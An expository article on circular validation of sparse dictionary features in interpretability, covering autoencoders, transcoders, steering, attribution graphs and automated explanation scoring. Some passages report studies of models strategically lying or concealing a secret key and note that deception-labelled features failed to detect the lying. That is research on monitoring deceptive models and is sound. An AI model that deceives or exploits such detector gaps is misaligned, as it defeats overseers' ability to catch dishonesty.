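# Circular validation of sparse dictionary features

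## Dictionary features and the tests used to confirm them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes internally. One of its main tools is the sparse dictionary, a large set of directions learned by a small auxiliary network. A few of these directions at a time are enough to rebuild the internal signals of the network under study. Researchers call each direction a feature and usually give it a label in plain words, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception", which they then test. Many common tests reuse parts of the same dictionary, and a test becomes circular when a feature would probably pass it even if the claim about the feature were false.

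### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, the activation vector, which changes from layer to layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at a single token. Each part adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small open model whose residual stream has 512 numbers for each token. These numbers define an arrow in a space with 512 axes. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights on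 the 512 numbers, and the weighted sum measures how far the arrow extends in that direction.

The individual numbers in a model's activations often don't stand for one thing each. Inside an MLP, a non-linear function acts on every number separately, which makes those numbers natural units, and researchers call them neurons. Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The axes of the residual stream are less likely than neurons to have individual meanings, because an engineer could apply any invertible linear map to them, undo it in the weights that follow, and have the same model.

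The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed and demonstrated in small models. On this hypothesis, a network represents more quantities than it has dimensions by giving each quantity its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one quantity slightly changes the readings along neighbouring directions. This interference is rare and does little harm if most quantities are absent most of the time.

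Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five quantities of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a quantity present at strength 1 produces a spurious reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour, which adds error to the output unless the network filters it out.

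The authors thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition also need not explain every polysemantic neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition and polysemanticity as related but distinct, with superposition a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose the hypothesis is right, and each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. The task is then to recover the list from the vectors alone. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two linear maps and a threshold. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by the company Anthropic, feature *i* has the activation

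$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the feature's encoder direction, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The encoder direction thus settles when the feature is active and how strongly. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the *F* features of the dictionary:

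$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction, the vector that feature *i* adds when it is active, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues forced each feature's encoder and decoder directions to be the same. Templeton and colleagues learned them separately, so the pattern that activates a feature can differ from the vector it adds.

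Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to each active feature's contribution, with a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise shrink the activations and lengthen the decoder vectors to match, which would lower the penalty without changing what any feature contributes. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the *k* largest activations for each token, which leaves the reconstruction error as the main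 loss.

The dictionaries have far more features than the activation spaces they describe have dimensions. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained three, the largest with about 34 million features, though about 65% of those were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The error term is the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct.

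Neither term of the loss depends on what a feature means or on what the network does next with the vector. The autoencoder could reach the same loss on the same vectors even if the later layers ignored half of the features it found. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token, which could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space densely with directions but would reveal no structure. Templeton and colleagues also call the loss only a proxy for what they want, which is interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour.

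It is therefore an assumption that a low loss means the dictionary has found the correct directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fundamental premise of the method that optimising reconstruction and sparsity together will align the learned directions with those of the model. The premise is reasonable if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, since those directions would then describe each activation with few terms, but it still needs to be tested. For that reason, it helps to distinguish two terms. A *feature* is any unit of the dictionary. A *network's own variable* is a quantity that the original network represents and computes with, whether or not any dictionary has found it.

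### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes a vector at one point in the network and is silent on how the network computes the next one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with the transcoder, which has the same encoder, threshold and decoder but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and has to produce that layer's *output*:

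$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(\mathbf{x})$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature *i*. The gain is that connections between features become easy to calculate. Leaving attention aside, the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. That dot product is the same for every input. A similar product, taken with the model's token embeddings, gives how much each possible input token would directly contribute to a feature's activation. For one feature in the small model GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the highest-scoring tokens all came from European surnames, primarily Polish ones, which suggests that the feature generally responds to such names.

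A transcoder's loss rewards matching a layer's output, which ties it slightly more closely to the network's computation than an autoencoder's loss. But the loss doesn't depend on whether the transcoder computes that output the way the layer does, or on what later layers do with it.

Recent work suggests that some dictionary features closely resemble single neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of their residual-stream features with every neuron in the preceding layers, and for 82% of the features even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. However, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder directions both lie close to those of a single MLP neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models, these "neuron features" made up 58% to 83% of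 all feature activations, with the highest share in the largest model. They also found that neurons look polysemantic when sampled across their whole range of activity, but score about as well as transcoder features when only their strongest activations are considered.

Neurons, at least in late layers, are therefore less mixed than the textbook picture suggests, but dictionaries still contain things that neurons lack. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, and checked whether the text that most strongly activated the selected unit contained the phrase. It did for about 76% of phrases when the units were dictionary features, and for almost none when they were neurons.

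### Four claims in one label

Someone who writes "this is the deception feature" may be claiming up to four things:

- Sensitivity: the feature is active on text that involves deception.
- Specificity: it is active on nothing else.
- Influence: raising or lowering its activation makes the model's behaviour more or less deceptive.
- Use: the original network itself computes with this unit when it deceives, with nobody intervening.

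A feature can have good specificity but poor sensitivity. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active almost exclusively on apostrophes, though some of its weaker activations are on other punctuation. It misses many apostrophes because separate features cover those in words like "we'll" and "don't", so calling it "the apostrophe feature" would be misleading.

Sensitivity is also harder to measure than specificity. Researchers can check specificity by collecting text on which the feature is active and looking for the concept. Checking sensitivity requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, and Templeton and colleagues report that they had difficulty producing one at scale. This difficulty matters most when someone wants to use a feature as an alarm. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) took features that had been automatically labelled as related to deception and lying, ran the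 model on obvious cases of strategic lying, and found that the features stayed inactive.

Specificity is also a matter of degree. Nearly all the strongest activations of Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature occur on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones occur on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Whether the label is right therefore depends on the activation threshold.

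A feature's influence is its effect on the output, and a researcher can establish it without determining what text the feature is active on. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) bases a label on influence alone. The experimenters gave a model prompts in which it could either reveal a secret key or conceal it, changed one feature's activation by five times its original value, and recorded whether the answer flipped. They listed every feature that flipped the answer, in either direction, as a "deception feature", for a total of 112.

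Most readers will take the word "the" to mean that the model uses the feature, which is the most demanding claim. Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring use from a label, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. When they set a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, Claude produced racist abuse, but they point out that this does not mean the model would do so in normal operation.

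The word "feature" can hide the difficulty. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces features as "interpretable building blocks that the model uses in its computations", so being used by the model is part of the definition. The paper concedes that sparse dictionaries are an imperfect way of finding such blocks, but it also calls the units of its own dictionary "features". An earlier research update in the Transformer Circuits Thread left open whether features of this kind are a network's "true features" or just a useful abstraction.

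### The three usual confirmations

Three procedures supply most of the evidence that researchers offer for such labels. Each of them takes something from the dictionary under test.

Explanation scoring starts from passages on which a feature is active. A language model writes a short description based on these passages, and the same model or another one uses the description to predict the feature's activation on further text. The explanation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and researchers take a high score as support for sensitivity and specificity.

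Steering means changing an activation along a chosen direction, here the feature's decoder direction, and observing what the network then does. Templeton and colleagues raised a feature for code errors while Claude was reading a correct program, and the model invented an error message. When they pushed the feature far below zero on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug. Steering is the standard evidence for influence, but Templeton and colleagues also took their results as compelling evidence of use, meaning how the model uses its features.

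Attribution graphs are meant to show directly how a model uses features. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLP layers with transcoder features and calculate, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. They then alter some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. They take a match as evidence that the model reaches its answer by the steps shown.

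## What makes a test of a feature circular

A test of a feature is informative to the extent that a true claim would pass it more often than a false one. A test can therefore reuse part of the dictionary and still be informative. Steering, for example, uses a direction from the dictionary, but the network's output can still stay the same or change in an unexpected way.

### Evidential strength

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pass supports a claim:

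$$\text{evidential strength} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds on a claim by the ratio of the probability that a true claim passes to the probability that a false one does. Suppose a researcher gives a claim even odds and expects a true claim to pass 80% of the time. If false claims pass 10% of the time, the ratio is 8 and a pass moves the odds to 8 to 1. If false claims also pass 80% of the time, the ratio is 1 and a pass changes nothing. Reuse does harm to the extent that it makes false claims more likely to pass and so pushes the ratio towards 1, which means circularity comes in degrees. Researchers can estimate how often false claims pass by running the same test on something that should fail it, such as a random dictionary.

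How strongly a test result supports a claim depends on the claim as well as the test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that anyone who says a sparse-autoencoder feature controls a capability is making a claim about causal influence, and should specify the exact quantity at issue. A steering result can be strong evidence that a direction has influence, because directions without influence rarely pass the test, but weak evidence that the network uses the feature when nobody intervenes.

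The ratio also depends on what would be true if the claim were false. Suppose a network's output depends on one direction in a space of 512 dimensions. A random unit vector typically overlaps with that direction by about 0.04, so a push of 4 units along the random vector typically changes the output by less than 0.2. A much larger change from the same push along the feature is good evidence that the feature is not a random direction, but it does little to rule out a blend of the direction that matters and another that the output ignores, because the blend would also have a large effect.

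### What each test borrows

Four parts of a test can depend on the dictionary: the examples, the direction in which the researcher changes an activation, the measuring instrument, and the judge who decides whether the feature has passed. The local replacement model in the table is a transcoder-based copy of the network, with error terms that make its output equal the original's. Researchers calculate an attribution graph from this copy.

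| Test | Examples | Direction changed | Measuring instrument | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the strongest examples | Passages that the encoder selected and that gave rise to the label | None | The feature's activation | Whoever wrote the label |
| Explanation scoring | Further text, which the encoder may also have selected | None | The feature's activation | A language model, sometimes the one that wrote the description |
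| Steering | Prompts that the researcher chose | The feature's decoder direction | The original network's output | A reader who usually knows the label |
| Attribution graph | A prompt that the researcher chose | None | The local replacement model | A researcher reading the features' labels |
| Intervention to check a graph | Usually the same prompt | Decoder directions of features in the graph | The original network, sometimes with dictionary activations as the readout | The graph's own predictions |

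A feature can fail a steering test because the effect is measured in the original network. In an attribution graph, the same dictionary is used both to propose the steps and to measure them. A judge who has seen a feature's label can also make a test circular, even though the judge isn't part of the dictionary, because the judge knows what result to look for.

### A merged feature that passes every test

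A network with a two-number activation vector shows how a false claim can pass all three confirmations. The network represents two variables, A with direction (1, 0) and B with direction (0, 1). Both are present at strength 1 in 95% of inputs, A alone is present in 2.5%, and B alone in the remaining 2.5%. The output equals the first number in the vector, so it depends only on A.

The network thus represents B but does not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give a parallel from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

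Now suppose that a dictionary for this network has a single feature, with the direction *d* = (0.71, 0.71). This is the vector (1, 1) scaled to length 1, and it serves as both encoder and decoder direction. The feature's activation is the dot product of *d* with the activation vector, provided that this exceeds 0.5, and zero otherwise. A researcher claims that the network computes its output from this merged variable, "A with B". The claim is false, but on a typical input it does well:

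- The activation on (1, 1) is 1.41. Multiplying it by *d* rebuilds the vector (1, 1), so the path through the feature contributes 1.0 to the output, which is the true output.
- Steering by 4 along *d* adds 2.83 to each number, and the output rises by 2.83.
- The label "A with B" fits 95% of the inputs on which the feature is active, and all of those on which it is most active.

The ratio comes from comparing the network with a second one for which the claim is true. The second network has the same activations, so it could have the same dictionary, but it outputs the average of the two numbers. It also gives 1.0 on (1, 1), steering by 4 along *d* also raises its output by 2.83, and the label fits the same examples. All three tests give identical results for the two networks, so the ratio is exactly 1, and running all three is no better than running one.

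The networks differ only on the inputs where A and B come apart:

| Input | Feature's activation | Output predicted by the feature's path | Actual output | Contribution of the error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.41 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A alone | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

The averaging network would output 0.5 on both of the last two inputs, as the path predicts. A single input with B alone is therefore enough to refute the claim. But one random input has a 95% chance of passing, which gives a ratio of only 1.05. With 50 random inputs, if a single mismatch counted as failure, a false claim would pass about 8% of the time and the ratio would rise to about 13. Averaging the mismatches would lose most of this gain, because the mean error is only 0.025.

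The error term hides both wrong predictions. On B alone, the feature reconstructs the vector (0, 1) as (0.5, 0.5), so the error term is (−0.5, 0.5). Adding it back lowers the predicted output from 0.5 to the correct value, 0. On A alone, adding the error term raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1, which is also correct. This correction would work for any dictionary, however bad, so a matching output is no evidence for the feature when the error term is included.

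The size of the error term is still informative, and researchers can report it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires anyone who builds a circuit from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, to also verify the transcoders' fidelity. In the toy case, that would mean removing the error term and checking the prediction on inputs that contain only A or only B.

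### Why training need not find the network's variables

Training with the loss from the previous section often would not rule out the merged feature. A dictionary with separate features for A and B reconstructs every input perfectly and has an average sparsity penalty of 1.95λ, where λ is the penalty's coefficient. The merged feature has an average reconstruction error of 0.025 but a penalty of only 1.38λ, so its total loss is lower whenever λ is above about 0.044.

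A larger dictionary does not solve the problem. A standard encoder can compute three features, one for A with B, one for A without B and one for B without A. Together they reconstruct every input perfectly with an average penalty of 1.39λ, so their loss is lower than that of the network's own two variables for every positive λ. The network has no variable for "A without B", and the dictionary contains that feature because it reduces the penalty.

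If A and B always occurred together, every activation vector would be (1, 1). Separate features and a merged one would then reconstruct the data equally well, so a researcher could not tell them apart by collecting more data from the same source. The researcher could still tell them apart by putting (1, 0) or (0, 1) into the network directly and observing the output.

When the data and the objective do not determine which underlying variables are correct, mathematicians call the variables non-identifiable. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that many combinations of dictionary and activations can produce the same reconstruction, especially when the dictionary has more features than the space has dimensions. Theorems that guarantee a unique answer need strong assumptions. One such assumption concerns the *spark* of a dictionary, the smallest number of its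 directions that can sum to zero with nonzero weights. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, no vector has two different descriptions with at most *m* active features each. Subtracting one description from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2*m* directions that equals zero, which the spark rules out.

*Enforcing Orderedness* also reports a recent result for autoencoders that keep only the *k* largest activations. If such an autoencoder reconstructs its data without error and its dictionary has a spark greater than 2*k*, its features are unique apart from their order and scale. The three-feature dictionary in the toy case meets these conditions, with one active feature per input, no error, and a spark of 3. Its features are therefore the only ones that meet them, but they are not the network's variables. A uniqueness theorem identifies the variables behind the data only if its assumptions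 about the data are true.

It is unclear whether real dictionaries meet even the mathematical conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that low overlap between directions is one condition that could make the activations recoverable, but that it is poorly understood whether sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries that qualify. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) lists two recent proofs that training recovers the true features. One of them, by Cui and colleagues, assumes extreme sparsity and directions at right angles or further apart. A and B are at right angles, but they are far from sparse because both are present in 95% of inputs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that no general theorem yet shows that recovered features are a model's unique and complete set of internal variables, and suggests treating a sparse autoencoder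 as a source of proposals.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarize the problem as "Validation is not identification". They argue that a good score on a measure such as the effect of steering does not show that the dictionary's directions are the model's own. Treating them as the model's own is an extra assumption, which they want researchers to state. They examined ten papers, including those by Templeton and colleagues and Dunefsky and colleagues, and found none with a section on such assumptions. In five, they judged that a validation score was used in place of the missing argument. They chose the papers by hand and a single person coded them, so the counts do not estimate how common the practice is. Their larger audit of 30 papers used titles, abstracts and publication details, which is a weak basis for judging what the full papers contain.

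A rotated dictionary would usually need more active features for the same reconstruction, so its loss would be higher. Lin and Liu therefore go too far when they also write that the decomposition is arbitrary up to rotation if no canonical set of directions exists. In the toy case, training has a definite best answer, but that answer is wrong.

### Double dipping in neuroscience

Brain researchers argued about a similar circularity well before sparse dictionaries existed. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) define "double dipping" as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. They demonstrated the danger with functional MRI, which measures activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. Participants looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether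 it was pleasant.

The researchers used all the scanning runs to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier appeared to identify both the type of object and the participant's task with more than 90% accuracy. When they put random numbers through the same procedure, they got equivalent results. Although they trained and tested the classifier on separate runs, they had already used the test runs to select the voxels.

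Selecting voxels with independent data reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that apparent finding had been an artefact. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained statistically significant, so that finding was real but had been inflated.

The same team simulated a brain region that responded equally to two conditions. They selected voxels with a comparison that favoured one condition, then tested whether the region responded more strongly to it. A sound test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 5 times in 100, but this one did so 20 times in 100. Even if the test detected every real effect, a positive result would be only about 5 times as likely with a real effect as without one, instead of 20 times.

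Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this type in 57 of the 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. A paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result, and many distortions may be small, so they did not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong. They also did not object to all reuse of data, since selecting and testing on the same data is harmless if the selection does not affect the test result when there is no real effect. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the selection must not increase the denominator, which is the probability that a false claim passes the test.

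The usual remedy is to test on fresh data, which guards against accidents of a particular sample. This would not expose the merged feature, because new inputs from the same source would again contain A and B together 95% of the time, and the false claim would again do well. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of knowledge, and the merged feature is more like the second kind. Its success reflects a real and repeatable pattern in the inputs, which a researcher can mistake for a discovery about how the network computes.

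### Construct validity in psychology

Fresh data matters more because nobody has a list of the network's true variables to compare with the dictionary. Psychologists have the same problem with qualities like anxiety, which no single observation defines. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed that a researcher set out how the quality relates to other qualities and to things people can observe, and then test the predictions that follow. They called this system of relations a nomological network.

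They give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, that supports the anxiety interpretation. If they have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, that counts against the ambition interpretation, which predicts a correlation. In the toy case, inputs with B alone likewise count against the merged variable, which predicts an output of 0.5 where the network gives 0.

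Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to varied predictions than to a larger number of similar ones, since similar predictions can succeed for the same wrong reason. The merged feature passed three tests because its direction contains A and typical inputs contain both variables. Multiplying the strengths of several tests is justified only if the tests would fail independently when the claim is false, and tests that share parts of a dictionary often would not fail independently.

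Their account also allows a measure to start from rough evidence. People first accepted the expansion of mercury as a sign of temperature because it roughly matched their sense of hot and cold. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch. For instance, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later developed a theory that explained why mercury expands with heat, and people eventually trusted thermometers over touch. A dictionary could earn trust similarly if its features led to regularities that its training did not build in.

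Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who reinterprets a test after a failed prediction to collect new data for the new interpretation. By the same standard, a researcher who changes a feature's label from "deception" to "deception in fiction" after finding a counterexample needs to test the new label on new examples, because the old ones cannot confirm it.

### Do labels confirm themselves?

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework from 2026, applies this tradition to claims about neural networks. *The Five Validity Types* traces the framework's idea of construct validity to Cronbach and Meehl. The framework adds four other kinds of validity. Under the framework, a claim is only as strong as the kind for which it has the least support. The framework's *Case Study* places sparse-autoencoder features as a class in the two lowest tiers, "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive". One of its criticisms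 is that researchers confirm a feature's label using the examples that most strongly activate the feature, although the label came from those same examples.

This objection is correct when applied to rereading the same examples. Someone who writes a description to fit ten passages will find that it fits them, whether or not it is true of the feature in general. The probability of a fit is close to 1 in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also close to 1.

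Explanation scoring on held-out examples is different, because the description has to predict the feature's activation on text that its writer did not see. If all ten passages happened to come from news articles and the writer described the feature as "news", new passages would probably expose the mistake, so a pass has a ratio above 1. The *Case Study* does not discuss this practice, and its charge of circularity does not apply here without qualification.

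A feature's activations define the feature, but its label is a separate claim that can be false. The *Case Study* also regards it as circular to say that a "deception" label would be wrong if the feature were inactive on deceptive text, because the activations define the feature. That reason doesn't apply to the label. In the experiment in *The Secret Agenda*, deception labels failed in this way when the features stayed inactive during obvious lying.

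The value of held-out scoring depends on how the fresh examples are selected. If they are the inputs with the highest encoder activation, then in the toy case all of them will contain both variables, and the labels "A", "B" and "A with B" will fit equally well. A random sample is only slightly better, because "A with B" fits 95% of it and each of the other two labels fits 97.5%. Separating the labels efficiently requires searching for inputs that contain one variable without the other. The *Case Study* recommends such checks, for example testing a "deception" feature on sarcasm, fiction and hypotheticals. It describes them as rare but gives no count.

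Even on well-chosen examples, a perfect explanation score would not show that the network uses the feature. The description "half strength for A or B alone, full strength for both" predicts the merged feature's activation on every possible input in the toy case, and does so equally well in the averaging network, which does use the feature. A feature's activation depends only on the activation vector and the encoder, so explanation scoring cannot show what the later layers do with the vector.

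## Explanations written and scored by language models

A dictionary with millions of features is too large to label by hand, so researchers have language models write and test the descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Other researchers then applied it to dictionary features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) and added several ways of scoring descriptions with less compute.

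### From activations to a description

The version by Paulo and colleagues has four steps:

1. They run the network and the encoder on 10 million tokens of web text, and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
2. For each feature, they select 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it is active.
3. A language model, the explainer, reads these passages with the active tokens highlighted and writes a short description.
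4. A language model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature is active in further passages, and the match with the recorded activations gives the explanation score.

In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, about 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, so the explainer had nothing to describe. Another 15% or so were active at most 200 times. An average explanation score therefore leaves out part of the dictionary.

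### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the original method, the scorer predicts a strength for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Bars denote averages over all tokens. The correlation is 1 if the predictions match the activations up to a change of scale, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

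EleutherAI, the research group that developed the open-source version, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer describes it as "the word 'stop'", the test text is "Please don't stop. The bus will stop here.", and each word counts as one token. The feature has a strength of 8 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other seven words. The scorer predicts 8 on both occurrences of "stop", so the correlation between predicted and actual strengths is 0.65. On the first sentence alone, it would be 1. The description is too broad, but this lowers the score only if the test includes text where "stop" appears and the feature is inactive.

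Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing as cheaper alternatives. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage carry marks, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens fit the description. Balanced accuracy is a common summary of such yes-or-no answers:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of active items accepted} + \text{share of inactive items rejected}\right)$$

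Guessing gives a detection score of 0.5. A test might use ten passages on which the "stop" feature is active and ten on which it is inactive. If none of the inactive passages contains "stop", the description "the word 'stop'" gets a perfect score of 1. If five of them contain the word in other uses, the scorer wrongly accepts those five, and the score falls to ½(1 + 0.5) = 0.75. Most random passages do not contain "stop", so choosing inactive passages at random would usually hide the fact that the description is too broad. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that how inactive examples are selected needs more work.

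Fuzzing penalizes this mistake even less. The marks in the active passages fall on "stop", and those in the inactive passages mostly on other words, so a description that names the right word but ignores its context can score very well. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using fuzzing and detection together.

People rated how well 81 descriptions matched passages on which the features were active. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. This suggests that a language model is a tolerable substitute for a human judge. But the people and the models judged the same kind of evidence, so agreement between them does not make the test any more independent of the dictionary.

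### What the encoder supplies

The encoder both selects the passages given to the explainer and supplies the correct answers for the test. A high score therefore shows that the feature can be described in words, but not that the network uses it.

OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its summary of the neuron research, giving the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The description "full stops" would get the same score either way.

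Bills and colleagues raised explanation scores without any reference to what the network does next. They had a model write an explanation for each of several random directions in one layer's activations. They then held the activations predicted from the explanation fixed and adjusted the direction to correlate better with them. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the research, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. The network might use some of these directions, but their high scores are no reason to think it does, because the procedure selected them for being easy to describe.

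Researchers use the encoder to find passages where a feature is active, which is hard to avoid when the feature is rare. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have about a 90% chance of containing neither, in which case it would not test a description that mentioned only Socrates.

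In many studies, researchers choose the passages that activate a feature most strongly to write its description, then test the description on similar passages. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling from the whole range of activations. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were concise and good at excluding inactive text, but they often failed on passages with weaker activations. A test restricted to strong activations would have missed this failure because it would have shared the description's bias. However, sampling from the whole range sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be useful.

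The test passages are not always new to the explainer, either. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, rebuilt test items with delphi, the current version of the open-source software. Delphi used the same random seed to draw passages for the explainer and the scorer, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 active test passages for each feature.

### High scores without the explanation

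How test items are built can also give away the answers. Chen studied fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores feature descriptions and their scores. The sample included 500 random features from a dictionary for GPT-2 small and 1,001 scoring runs by language models.

A typical run had twenty active passages and five inactive ones. Each active passage was a window of 17 tokens, cut around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. The marks therefore almost always included the ninth token in active passages and almost never did in inactive ones. Chen tried the rule "answer yes if the ninth token is marked", which uses neither the description nor the words in the passage. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models, which had both.

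A rule based only on the *number* of marks reached 0.969, because inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9. Chen also gives an upper limit for any such rule. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of the marks in active and inactive passages, then

$$\mathrm{BA} \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\right)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If researchers drew the marks for inactive passages from the same distribution as those for active ones, no rule based on marks alone could beat 0.5 on average. Chen derived this repair but did not build such a test.

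The figure of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen reconstructed from the scoring software, because Neuronpedia did not store them. Chen also had to infer the software's exact version. The main uncertainty is where the marks in inactive passages fell. If their positions were random, the ninth-token rule would average 0.880, still above 0.838, but it would beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, a margin that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16). Uncertainty about positions does not affect the rule based on the number of marks.

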